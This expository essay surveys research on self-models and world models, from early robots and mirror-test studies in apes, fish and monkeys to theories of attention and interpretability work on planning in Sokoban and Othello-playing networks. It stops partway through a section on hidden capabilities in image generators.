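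Robots of the 1960s and 1970s, such as Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, turned camera images into a description of the room, used it to plan, and then carried out the plan. They were slow and worked best in rooms that engineers had simplified. In the mid-1980s, Brooks began building robots in layers at MIT. The bottom layer of his robot Allen used sonar to keep it from hitting things. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third picked out distant places and steered it towards them. Each layer linked sensing to movement by itself. A higher layer could override a lower one, which otherwise carried on as before. Brooks could therefore test each layer in the real world before adding another.

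In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks concluded that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. A robot can check for a chair in front of it by looking, and what it sees will be up to date. He thought that observers attribute a central plan to such a robot, when its apparent purpose comes from many separate responses to its surroundings. This is a strong form of the sceptic's position, because the explicit model exists only in the observer's description.

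Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and act. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well, but comparatively little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. This supports the claim that reasoning evolved late, but an ability that evolved late can still control behaviour. Language models have since learned to reason in words without first learning to move around. That fits his view that moving and sensing are the harder problems, but not his view that engineers had to solve them first.

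Brooks's slogan works only when an agent can sense the relevant part of the world. The philosopher David Kirsh objected in 1991 that much human behaviour concerns things that are absent, such as next week's weather or the consequences of an action nobody has taken. Even the desert ant can't see its nest and has to keep a running total of its movements instead. Brooks's own laboratory soon faced the same problem. Maja Matarić built a robot there called Toto, which followed walls, recorded landmarks as it passed them and linked them into a network. When told to go to a particular landmark, it used the network to find a route. Toto kept to the layered style, since each landmark was itself a small active unit, but it had a map. The later theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model was partly an answer to Brooks.

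The story of the wasp suited his outlook, and Keijzer lists a 2002 book by Brooks among the many works that repeat it.

### A robot that works out its own shape

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson took the opposite approach in *Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling* (2006). Their robot, which had four legs and eight motorised joints, started with a list of its parts but no information about how they fitted together and no built-in way of walking.

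First the robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. A computer search then produced several simulated bodies that could explain the result. For example, a leg part might attach to the main body in one and to the end of a different leg in another. The robot next looked for a movement for which these candidates predicted different results, because the outcome would rule some of them out. It made that movement, improved the candidates and repeated the process. After 16 movements it took the best candidate, tested ways of walking in simulation, and used the most successful one on the real floor.

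Choosing movements in this way produced better self-models than making the same number of random ones. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's sensor readings no longer matched its predictions. It revised its model to include the shorter leg and worked out a different way to walk. Putting an ant on stilts creates a similar mismatch between body and expectation, but the ant doesn't adjust and walks past its nest.

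In this design the robot builds its self-model first and then uses it to produce the skill. The self-model is also explicit in the weaker sense, because the robot uses the same model to predict tilt, choose informative movements and find a gait. This use of a model is closer to what Craik described than anything an insect is known to do. The robot's own contribution is less clear, since the researchers supplied the parts list and the laws of physics, and the real robot did not move exactly as its model predicted.

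A robot can also recover from damage without revising its self-model. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits computed beforehand in a simulation of its undamaged body. After being damaged, the robot tried a few promising gaits and kept one that worked, usually within two minutes, without diagnosing what was wrong. The simulation was a self-model, but the robot didn't need to correct it to walk again.

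In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson gave their robot less information at the start than the earlier robot had. Neural networks use a short video of the robot moving, taken with an ordinary camera, to learn to predict what space its body will fill at any setting of its motors. They do this without a description of its parts and joints. The robot can then plan a movement before making it. If something bends its arm, the robot can detect that its body no longer matches the prediction, learn the new shape from more video and plan with that.

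## Animals that recognise themselves or judge their own certainty

Engineers can give a robot a model of its own body, but an animal can only inherit or learn one. If only humans and a few apes have self-models, then self-models evolved late, after animals had lived without them for hundreds of millions of years. If fish and insects have them too, self-models may be nearly as old as skilled behaviour. Animals cannot describe themselves, so researchers test whether they recognise themselves in mirrors and whether they act differently when they are likely to be wrong.

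### The mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the standard test of self-recognition in 1970. Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026) recounts that he gave four chimpanzees, housed alone, a mirror for ten days. At first they threatened the reflection, but after a few days they used it to groom themselves and pick food from their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetised them and dabbed an odourless red dye on one eyebrow and one ear. When they next saw themselves in the mirror, they touched the marks, and one sniffed its fingers. Two marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not inspect their marks within half an hour, so the dye alone did not seem to attract attention. Three species of macaque treated their reflections as strangers.

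B. F. Skinner and colleagues replied in 1981 by training three pigeons to use a mirror to find and peck at dots on the walls of their box. The pigeons then pecked at dots on their own chests that a bib hid from direct view. Gallup compared this to teaching someone the answers to an IQ test. He argued that an animal should pass the mirror test without training and also use the mirror to explore other parts of its body.

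Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, collected the mirror-test pass rates reported for several species, including cleaner fish.

| Species | Number tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | about 40% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Gorilla | 15 | about 30% |
| Asian elephant | 3 | about 30% |
| Magpie | 5 | about 40% |
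| Dolphin | 4 | 100% |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 94% |

Some of these passes are disputed. A dolphin cannot touch a mark, so researchers have to judge whether the dolphin is looking at it. The one elephant that passed ignored its marks two months later. Gallup and his colleague James Anderson accepted only the evidence for chimpanzees and, less firmly, orangutans.

Failures are ambiguous too. Gorillas usually avoid looking at each other's faces, which may stop them studying their own. Elephants cover themselves in mud, so they may not care about a spot of paint. Most chimpanzees fail, so a single failure is weak evidence that an animal has no self-model.

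### A fish that passes

The biologist Masanori Kohda looked for an animal that would care about a mark. He chose the cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off other fish, and gave it a brown mark that looks like a parasite. Fish have no hands, but they scrape themselves against rock or sand to remove irritants.

In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) gave mirrors to ten wild-caught wrasse. Seven attacked their reflections, but the fighting stopped within a week. On the third and fourth days these fish made odd movements in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down, about 36 times an hour. They did not do this in front of a real fish behind glass. The researchers then injected marks under the skin of eight fish, four of them on the throat, which a wrasse can see only in a mirror. Three of those four scraped their throats,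 37 times in all, when the mark was brown and the mirror was uncovered. They never did so when the mark was transparent or the mirror was covered.

The researchers concluded only that the fish treated the reflection as their own body, not that they were self-aware. Critics doubted even this limited conclusion. Frans de Waal, in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, thought the odd movements were hard to interpret. Gallup and Anderson suggested that the fish might feel the injected mark, or might scrape in response to seeing a mark on what they took to be another fish, much as people yawn when others do.

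In the 2022 study, Kohda and colleagues tested these alternatives. All 14 fish given a brown mark in the standard test scraped their throats in front of the mirror, but blue and green marks of the same material did not have this effect. When the researchers injected the mark more deeply, the fish scraped with or without a mirror, so a fish that feels a mark doesn't need to see it. The most informative control used six fish with brown marks under their skin that could see another marked fish through glass. None of them scraped.

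The fish might still have been responding only to the match between their own movements and those of the reflection. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing photographs, which do not move, to ten wrasse before and after the mirror test. Beforehand, the fish attacked their own picture about as often as a stranger's (24.5 and 26.6 times in five minutes). Afterwards, they attacked a stranger's picture 20.2 times and their own only 1.4 times. They also attacked a picture of their own face on a stranger's body only 2.1 times, but attacked a stranger's face on their own body 19.0 times.

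In a further experiment, the fish attacked a familiar neighbour's picture 9.1 times and their own 1.5 times when both appeared where a neighbour should not have been. This suggests that they had not just become used to the face in the mirror, as they do to a neighbour's. Six of eight other fish scraped their throats after seeing their own photograph with a brown mark added, but none did so after seeing a marked photograph of a familiar fish. This is weaker evidence than the count of six suggests, because one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes and three fish made only one each.

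These experiments make it likely that a wrasse can learn what it looks like. But Kohda co-authored all the studies, and Gallup and Anderson's criteria include positive results from different laboratories if possible.

The photographs also help show when the fish formed an image of themselves. Before they had used a mirror, they attacked pictures of themselves, so they apparently had no image of their own faces. They formed one after they were already skilled at finding parasites and defending territory, and it then changed whom they attacked and when they scraped. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, found that the fish also used what they learned from a mirror to judge size. Wrasse that had passed the mirror test stopped confronting photographs of fish 10% larger than themselves, but still confronted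 smaller ones. If the fish use the same image of the body for all of this, it is explicit in the weaker sense.

Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, argue that the fish had some sense of self before they saw a mirror. They marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, and six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing their reflections. The researchers think this is too fast for the fish to have acquired a sense of self from the mirror.

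That conclusion is less secure. In the 2022 study, five of nine such fish had scraped within two hours, and the authors expected sceptics to count this against self-recognition, because an animal new to mirrors was supposed to fail. The two experiments may also not be independent, since the average delay announced in Osaka Metropolitan University's *Cleaner fish show intelligence typical of mammals* (2026) is 82 minutes, the same as in the 2022 paper. Sogawa also suggested there that the fish had probably sensed something unusual on their bodies and then saw a matching image in the mirror, which is close to the critics' idea that touch and sight work together. The fish must already have had some information about their own movements to compare with the reflection, but that could be as implicit as an ant's measure of its stride.

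### Monkeys that pass after training

Rhesus monkeys normally fail the mirror test, but Liangtang Chang and colleagues in Shanghai reported in 2015 that the monkeys could learn to pass. The researchers sat monkeys in front of a mirror, shone a skin-irritating laser on their faces, and gave them food for touching the spot. After two to five weeks, the monkeys also touched spots made by a harmless light or an odourless dye. Back in their home cages, five of the seven trained monkeys touched marks on their faces or ears and then looked at or smelled their fingers. They also used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see. Four monkeys that had a mirror but no training did none of this.

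Gallup's objection to the pigeons applies to part of this result. The researchers had rewarded the monkeys for touching marks on their faces, so the monkeys may only have been repeating a newly learned response when they touched marks again. The objection applies less well to the exploration, which nobody had rewarded.

In 2017 the same group trained three monkeys without shining the light on their faces. The monkeys learned to touch a spot of light on a board beside them that they could see only in the mirror. When the light later fell on their faces, all three touched the right place. They also passed the standard mark test and used the mirror to explore their bodies. The training had taught them where things seen in a mirror are, and they applied this to themselves without further instruction.

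A few weeks of training probably did not create a self-model from nothing. An untrained monkey can scratch an itch on its head without looking, so it already has some model of where its body parts are. The training probably connected this model to what the monkey saw in the mirror. Treating a mark on its face as just another place in the room could explain how a monkey touched it, but not why it then examined the rest of its body. Distillations adds that monkeys with large head implants, which they could easily feel, began to investigate their bodies in mirrors without training. Many monkeys may therefore fail the mirror test because their self-model is not connected to what they see in the mirror.

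### Whether a monkey knows that it remembers

A self-model can also cover abilities and states, such as whether one remembers something. Robert Hampton tested this in 2001 with two rhesus monkeys. Each trial began with a picture on a touchscreen, followed by a delay. The monkey could then take a memory test or decline it. In the test it had to pick the earlier picture out of four, and it received a peanut if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. If it declined, it received an ordinary food pellet, which it liked less than a peanut. On a third of trials it had to take the test.

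Suppose p is the monkey's chance of being right on a given trial, and u is how much it values a food. It should take the test when

p × u(peanut) > u(pellet)

The monkey can follow this rule only if something inside it varies with p from one trial to the next. If so, it will decline tests mostly when its memory is poor, and will be more accurate on the tests it chooses than on those it is forced to take. If it declines at random, it will be equally accurate on both.

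Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they had chosen. Hampton had made them choose before the four pictures appeared, so they could not have declined because the pictures looked difficult. He also left out the first picture on some trials, in case the monkeys were relying on some outward cue, such as how attentive they had been. They declined more often on those trials, and also after longer delays. Researchers have used related tests since 1995 with animals from dolphins to bees, and have more recently adapted them to language models.

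The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that the monkeys' choices depend on how well they remember, but denies that they need to represent their own memory. On his account, a strong memory of the picture makes the test attractive because the monkey strongly expects a peanut. When the memory is weak, the monkey expects the peanut less, and may also feel uneasy about the test and choose the safer option. The monkey would have beliefs, desires and feelings about food and pictures, but none about its own mind.

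Other experiments limit how simple the explanation can be. Nate Kornell and colleagues reported in 2007 that two monkeys that had learned to bet on their perceptual judgements could immediately bet sensibly in a memory task, so they had learned more than what to do with particular pictures. In 2017 Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily silenced small areas of monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The monkeys recognised pictures as well as before but became worse at betting on whether they were right. So the brain seems to process a memory's strength beyond what remembering requires.

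Carruthers can still reply that a general feeling of unease would carry over to new tasks, and that the silenced brain areas might turn weak memories into unease. But a signal that tracks the reliability of one's own memory, and works in several tasks, is a modest self-model. Opt-out tests cannot show whether the monkey also understands the signal as being about memory. On either account, the signal forms before the monkey chooses and affects the choice, so it does not arise only after the behaviour is settled.

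### How old self-models are

Gallup thought that self-awareness evolved once, in an ancestor of the great apes, and brought with it the ability to think about one's own future and about other minds. The psychologist Alain Morin uses a stricter standard, on which full self-awareness requires inner speech. He thinks that even if wrasse have an image of themselves, that image is a very limited part of self-awareness. On either view, explicit self-models arose late and rarely, in animals that already behaved competently.

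Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, propose instead that the early ancestors of today's vertebrates already had mental representations of themselves. A more basic kind, which links an animal's movements to the sensations they cause, might go back to the first animals with central nervous systems, in which case insects would have it too.

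Wotton (2024) argues in *The Philosopher and the Beetle* that if an influential theory of attention applies to beetles, they must represent themselves explicitly. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensations, and attention consists in giving more weight to the prediction errors it estimates to be reliable. Some of those errors concern the animal itself, and Wotton argues that the animal must represent itself explicitly to attend to them. He leaves open whether we should accept this conclusion or give up part of the theory.

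*A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) takes a third position, treating the self as a pattern of several dimensions, including bodily, emotional, social and reflective ones, rather than a single scale. An animal can have more or less of each dimension, and none is essential to having a self. For example, ants might have the emotional dimension without the reflective one.

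| Position | When self-models evolved | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Late and rare | Once, among the great apes, or only with language | A fish passes the test that was meant to identify them |
| Widespread | In early vertebrates, with simpler forms in the first animals that had brains | Most species fail the mirror test, so many failures must be misleading |
| Graded along several dimensions | Different parts at different times in different lineages | Almost any result would fit |

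Kohda and colleagues suggest testing whether the failures are misleading by repeating the mirror test with marks each species cares about. In one experiment they mention that comes close to this, marmosets that knew how to use a mirror saw themselves with a spot of chocolate cream, a favourite food, and tried to eat it off the reflection. This is only one species, but the result does not support the idea that animals generally fail because the marks do not interest them.

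Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a self-model. Implicit models of the body are probably very old, since even an ant's navigation depends on one. Fish and monkeys show that some explicit self-models do not need a large brain or language. But a wrasse forms an image of its face only after it encounters a mirror, so the image does not show how wrasse represented themselves before that, or whether their ancestors had a self-model.

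### A model that controls attention

If self-models are old, they were probably useful for something other than recognising oneself in a mirror. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that one of them helps to control attention. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, call this model the attention schema and compare it to the body schema, the brain's simplified model of the body. It is hard to steer attention without a model of what one is attending to, just as it is hard to steer an arm without knowing where it is. The attention schema leaves out how attention works, and its simplified content leads the brain to conclude that it has subjective experience. *Illusionism Big and Small* explains that having such a model does not mean deliberately thinking about one's own attention, so the model need not be reportable in words.

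Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether a network would learn an attention schema without having one built in. The network had to follow a ball falling through a grid of random black pixels and catch it with a paddle. It controlled a small window of "attention" inside which the noise disappeared. It could also move a black square freely on a separate display.

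The network learned to use the square to keep track of its own attention. Another network could locate the window exactly from the square 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random. The trained network scored 3.74 out of 4 for following the ball and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. When the researchers made the square move at random, these scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. A network trained without the square never learned the task properly. The square was most useful at moderate noise levels, when the window was hard to locate from the picture alone.

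This is good evidence that the model controls behaviour, though the researchers had made the model easy to learn by giving the square the same size and starting position as the window. The network also had no other memory, so it may have needed the square to keep track of where it had moved its attention. But when every pixel outside the window was black, the window was easy to see, and scrambling the square barely affected performance, even though the square still carried information about attention.

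A model of one's own attention may also help in understanding the attention of others. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained networks to classify pictures and trained some of them to predict their own attention as well. These networks were better at learning to tell another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Their own attention was also easier for other networks to classify, and pairs of them did better at painting a scene together. The benefits appeared only in tasks that involved judging or predicting another network's attention, so greater network complexity alone does not explain them. Farrell and colleagues had expected the networks to become easier to read, because earlier networks trained to predict their own activity became simpler and more regular. A self-model can therefore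 make the system it describes more predictable.

### A model that comes from prediction

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains the origin of self-models differently. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns by predicting what will happen next, including which of its own concepts will become active. A baby might learn to expect cars when she sees a street. But sometimes she thinks of a car because she wants to go for a drive, and her brain can't predict that thought from anything outside her head, so it has to model itself. This requires no separate mechanism for self-awareness, and Byrnes thinks the brains of all vertebrates have some incentive to build such models, though a fish's would be very different from ours.

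Byrnes argues that for most people this model includes an "active self" that makes decisions and exercises free will. We learn early that animals and people do things we cannot predict in detail, although we can often predict what they will achieve. Our own planning looks the same from the inside. We don't know which plan will come to mind, but it will probably serve something we want. So the brain infers an agent in the head that causes our decisions and has no prior causes. Byrnes thinks no such agent exists. On his account, the concept of an active self is a learned summary of how the brain behaves and has no special place in producing that behaviour.

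A person can carry out a plan with several steps even though the active self enters the decision late, if at all. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit might empty a bag, take the cigarettes from the bottom and put everything else back without reflecting on what she is doing. She may later say that she wasn't herself.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that a self-model can influence a decision while misdescribing how it is made. People can find the thought of themselves doing something attractive or unpleasant in its own right, and this affects whether they do it. Someone who likes to think of herself as a person who swims in cold water is more likely to get in, even though the water itself puts her off.

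The two theories make different predictions about when the model develops. Graziano dates selective attention to about half a billion years ago, with top-down control and then a model of attention evolving later. Within an animal's life, though, good control of attention should depend on the model, so the two should develop together. Byrnes's theory implies that the model follows behaviour more closely, because a brain must produce thoughts and actions before it can learn to predict them. Cleeremans and colleagues' proposal that the brain learns to redescribe its own activity has a similar implication.

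They also disagree about the effects of changing the self-model. On Graziano's theory, disrupting the attention schema should make attention harder to control, as it did in the ball-catching network, while Byrnes's theory implies that a person could lose the active self and still plan and act competently. Byrnes points to people who report, often after years of meditation, that they no longer experience an active self. Their reports may be inaccurate, as people's accounts of their own decisions often are. They may also still have an attention schema without noticing it, so both theories could be right about different self-models.

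## Game-playing networks that were never given a model

Graziano and Byrnes disagree about when a self-model forms. This is hard to settle in an animal because nobody can record everything its brain does as it grows up. With an artificial network, researchers can save copies throughout training and compare them. Game-playing networks are especially useful. Their designers rewarded them for playing well or trained them to predict the next move, but usually gave them no model of the game. If such a network contains a model, training must have produced it, and researchers can check the saved copies to see whether it formed before or after the skill.

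### An agent that plans its way through a puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes around a small warehouse and onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless move can make a level unsolvable, which is why researchers often use the game to study planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The agent is model-free by design, but it may still have learned a model. Its memory has the same layout as the 8×8 board, with three layers that each keep 32 numbers for every square and update them three times before each move. Earlier studies had found that agents of this kind solve more levels when made to stand still for a few steps first, as if they were using the time to think. But a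 large set of learned rules of thumb might also produce behaviour that looks like planning.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, so they trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would step onto each square again, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square, and which way. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for a single square, which limited its ability to compute the answer independently. The probes did far better than similar ones given the picture of the board instead.

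When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive updates, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once until they met. Sometimes an obvious route appeared first, and then a longer one that would work replaced it. If the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way round it. If they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, it sometimes kept to the old route. It even formed routes on boards where it had no position and could not move anything.

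In a set of specially built levels, the agent used the extra time to correct its plan. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. In the longest corridors, the agent's plan at first included this mistake. While the agent stood still, its planned route grew backwards from the far end to the entrance, and the plan then changed to pushing the near box aside. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no pause when the corridor was two squares long, but three steps of standing still when it was fourteen.

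### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether these plans control the agent by editing them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without edits, it took the short one. They then added the pattern for "will never step here" to the agent's memory of each square on the short path, and the pattern for stepping onto the first square of the long path. In another 200 levels, they did the same with the route for pushing a box. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

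| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same edit with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same edit with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random patterns varied widely between repeats, but the edits clearly worked better. They might still have worked for a simpler reason than planning, since the pattern for "will never step here" could directly deter the agent from entering a location. When the researchers left that pattern out, success fell much more for the agent's own path than for the boxes. The box results are therefore better evidence of planning, even though their success rates are lower.

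Another experiment is harder to explain by keep-out signs. In 200 corridor levels, the agent never succeeded unless it first had time to stand still. Bush and colleagues added a single step to its plan, such as walking into the corridor or pushing the near box aside. With the right step added, the agent could solve levels without the pause it otherwise needed. The added step seems to have supplied the conclusion that the agent would have reached with more time.

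These plans contain a small self-model because they predict where the agent will go. Byrnes thinks a brain learns to predict its own actions after it starts producing them. In the Sokoban agent, the prediction comes before the move and helps cause it.

### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read its plans and how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve only if it first stood still for five steps. The two measures rose together. The agent began to benefit reliably from the pause only once its plans were fairly well formed, and both changes happened early in training.

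So there is no sign of a stage at which the agent behaved like a planner but had no plans. But the evidence is a correlation, and erratic movement early in training may explain part of it. The probes predict what the agent will do, which is harder when it moves erratically, whether or not it has a plan. The researchers also measured how much the plans improved during the pause, which is less open to this objection. The agent began to improve its plans during the pause at about the same point in training as the pause began to help it solve levels. These results concern the benefit of a pause rather than overall skill, so the agent may have been solving easy levels before it had good plans.

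It is debatable whether the agent's model is explicit. The plan is a separate item that researchers can read and change, and the agent can form one on boards with five or six boxes, although it trained with four. But it uses the plan only to choose moves. The knowledge of how boxes behave that it needs for planning lies in the network's weights, and nobody has shown that the agent can use that knowledge for anything else. Bush and colleagues call it an implicit world model. The agent's design also helped it learn to plan, because its memory already matched the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but left open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

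### A board inside a network that only read moves

Othello-GPT is an earlier and better-known case, and its input did not include the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then become the player's. One move can change several squares, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

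Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model on such lists of moves. It learned to predict the next move without being told the rules or the shape of the board. One version learned from about 140,000 real games and another from millions of random but legal ones. The second almost always predicts legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

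The researchers then tried to read the state of the board from the network's activations. Their nonlinear probes had an error rate of 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one, but linear probes did badly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the probes had looked for black and white discs, whereas the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes that looked for this distinction were right more than 99% of the time from the end of the fourth of the network's eight layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this code suits the task better, because the network alternates between the two players and the rules treat them alike. A linear probe could read the board even from a network with a single layer.

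*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to discovering that something that has been calling out legal moves for your game has also laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board. You would conclude that it was keeping track of the game. To be sure that it used the seeds, you could move one and listen for a different call. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an equivalent test by Nanda's group, who pushed the network's record of an empty square towards "mine" and found that its predicted moves changed. The network therefore has an internal board that affects its output.

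Most of this work examined finished networks, so it shows that the internal board matters but not when it formed.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models of different designs. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, the error rate ranged from about 34% to 77%. Prior training on ordinary text often made the models worse. The researchers compared the models' internal representations with one another instead of training probes for each square. A simple mapping could match one model's representations to another's with up to 99% accuracy, even without examples of matching pairs. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn the layout of the board.

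Agreement between the models does not show that any of them uses this layout. The models also did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Their error rate was about 3% to 6% even after training on the full set of random games, and about 22% to 37% after training on the full set of real games.

### One board or many small rules

Jennifer Lin and colleagues offered a rival reading in 2024, describing Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". They found individual units that follow very local rules. One responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4, and then updates three squares in that row. A network could use thousands of such rules to play legally without representing the general idea of trapping a line of discs.

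Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules systematically. They tried to predict each unit's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in one of the layers that choose legal moves. They also switched off the units that seemed to detect one way of making a square legal, such as a particular diagonal. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases when that line made it legal, and in 7.9% when a different line did. The units therefore help the network find these moves, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to find it.

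The two readings conflict less than they seem to. According to Singh and colleagues, the network first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to find legal moves, using local rules for both steps. It can therefore keep a single record of the board while using many separate rules, much as a child might know where every chess piece stands but have learned how a bishop moves separately for each square. The record of the board is a world model, but a theory of Othello would need something more general, which the local rules suggest the network lacks.

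Some versions of Othello-GPT do not represent even the board reliably. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports a finding by Vafa and colleagues about a version trained on real championship games. When two openings led to the same position, it could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid, much as directions in Manhattan failed when a few streets closed. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Its training covered a much wider range of positions, so it could rely less on familiar sequences.

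Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games and found that it gives illegal moves a total probability of at most about 7%, peaking near the end of the game. Probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped nothing or came out of turn. The researchers did not test whether the network uses this information, so the probe results show less about how it chooses moves than the experiments with edited boards do.

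### Foragers that keep track of where they are

Sokoban and Othello have small boards and complete information. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a world more like an animal's. Their agent lives on a 96×96 grid but sees only a small window around itself. It has to find water and patches of food that run out, avoid predators and sleep. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. When it dies, it starts again in a new arena.

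Early in training, the agent mostly stayed near its starting point. After about 20,000 rounds, it abruptly began to travel further, make more tools and balance food against water. In each new arena, the trained agent first explored in widening loops, then went more directly between places where it had found food. It preferred patches it had visited recently, where it had seen more food and met fewer predators. The researchers could estimate from its internal state where it would be 50 to 100 steps later, and took this as a sign of planning.

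Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later account of the work, stress that nothing in the agent's training rewarded planning or predicting how the world would change. But the researchers did help the agent by training it to report its position relative to its starting point, which is roughly what a desert ant's running total provides. Without this extra goal, they could not decode the agent's future position from its internal state better than chance. The agent also performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

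The comparison is better evidence about self-models than about planning. Training an agent to keep track of its own location seems to have helped it where distances were long, so this self-model probably contributed to the skill. The forecast of its future position is weaker evidence of planning, because if an agent knows where it is and is walking steadily towards food, its position some steps later is easy to guess even if it hasn't planned the route. In Sokoban, the researchers edited the plan and the agent followed the new one, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues did no such test.

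### Signals about oneself without any human language

Language models learn from text full of the word "I", so when one talks about itself, it may only be repeating a pattern. Wu and Xiao (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* by training pairs of agents that had never seen any text.

Each agent had a state (0, 1 or 2) that its partner could not see. In each of ten steps, it had to choose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's. For example, if the partner's state was 2, the agent's own context number was 1 and the step number was 3, the right choice for the second action was 0, the remainder when 2 + 1 + 3 is divided by 3. The agent knew its context number and the step number but could learn its partner's state only from its partner. Each agent could send one of seven signals per step, including silence.

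The agents learned to send signals that carried information about their own state. Each pair invented its own code. When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, it did little better than with no signals at all, because it had learned to understand its original partner's code rather than its own. When the researchers hid an agent's state after the first step, probes could still read that state from the agent's memory at every later step. The probes could read the partner's state only at chance level at first, but almost perfectly two steps later.

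Wu and Xiao do not find these two results surprising, because the task requires the agents to share their states and the agents are built with a memory. They put more weight on a third result. They gave each agent an echo of its own last signal and replaced the echo with a random signal a quarter of the time. An agent was 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak after a false echo than after a true one, but the false echo made almost no difference to its partner (0.1 points). The effect appeared in all ten training runs, though it was only 1.4 points in one. Agents trained without an echo communicated just as well but did not respond this way.

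The agents evidently compare what they sent with what came back, which is a modest form of self-monitoring but much less than a concept of self. They never had to work out who had sent a signal, because each signal arrived through a known channel, and the researchers supplied the echo that made the comparison possible. Wu and Xiao deliberately leave aside whether the agents experience anything. The agents could not do the task well without signals about their own state, so those signals did not come after the skill.

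### Knowledge that appears before performance

Training records can also show whether a network has the knowledge it needs before it performs well. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained networks to generate pictures from instructions. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then asked for small blue circles, which the networks had never seen.

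With ordinary instructions, some networks produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never learned to. Park and colleagues then took copies from earlier in training and adjusted their internal representation of the instruction, adding or subtracting the parts that stood for "blue" or "small". With this adjustment, all five networks could produce the right picture from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the instruction itself also worked from about that point, but neither method worked earlier.

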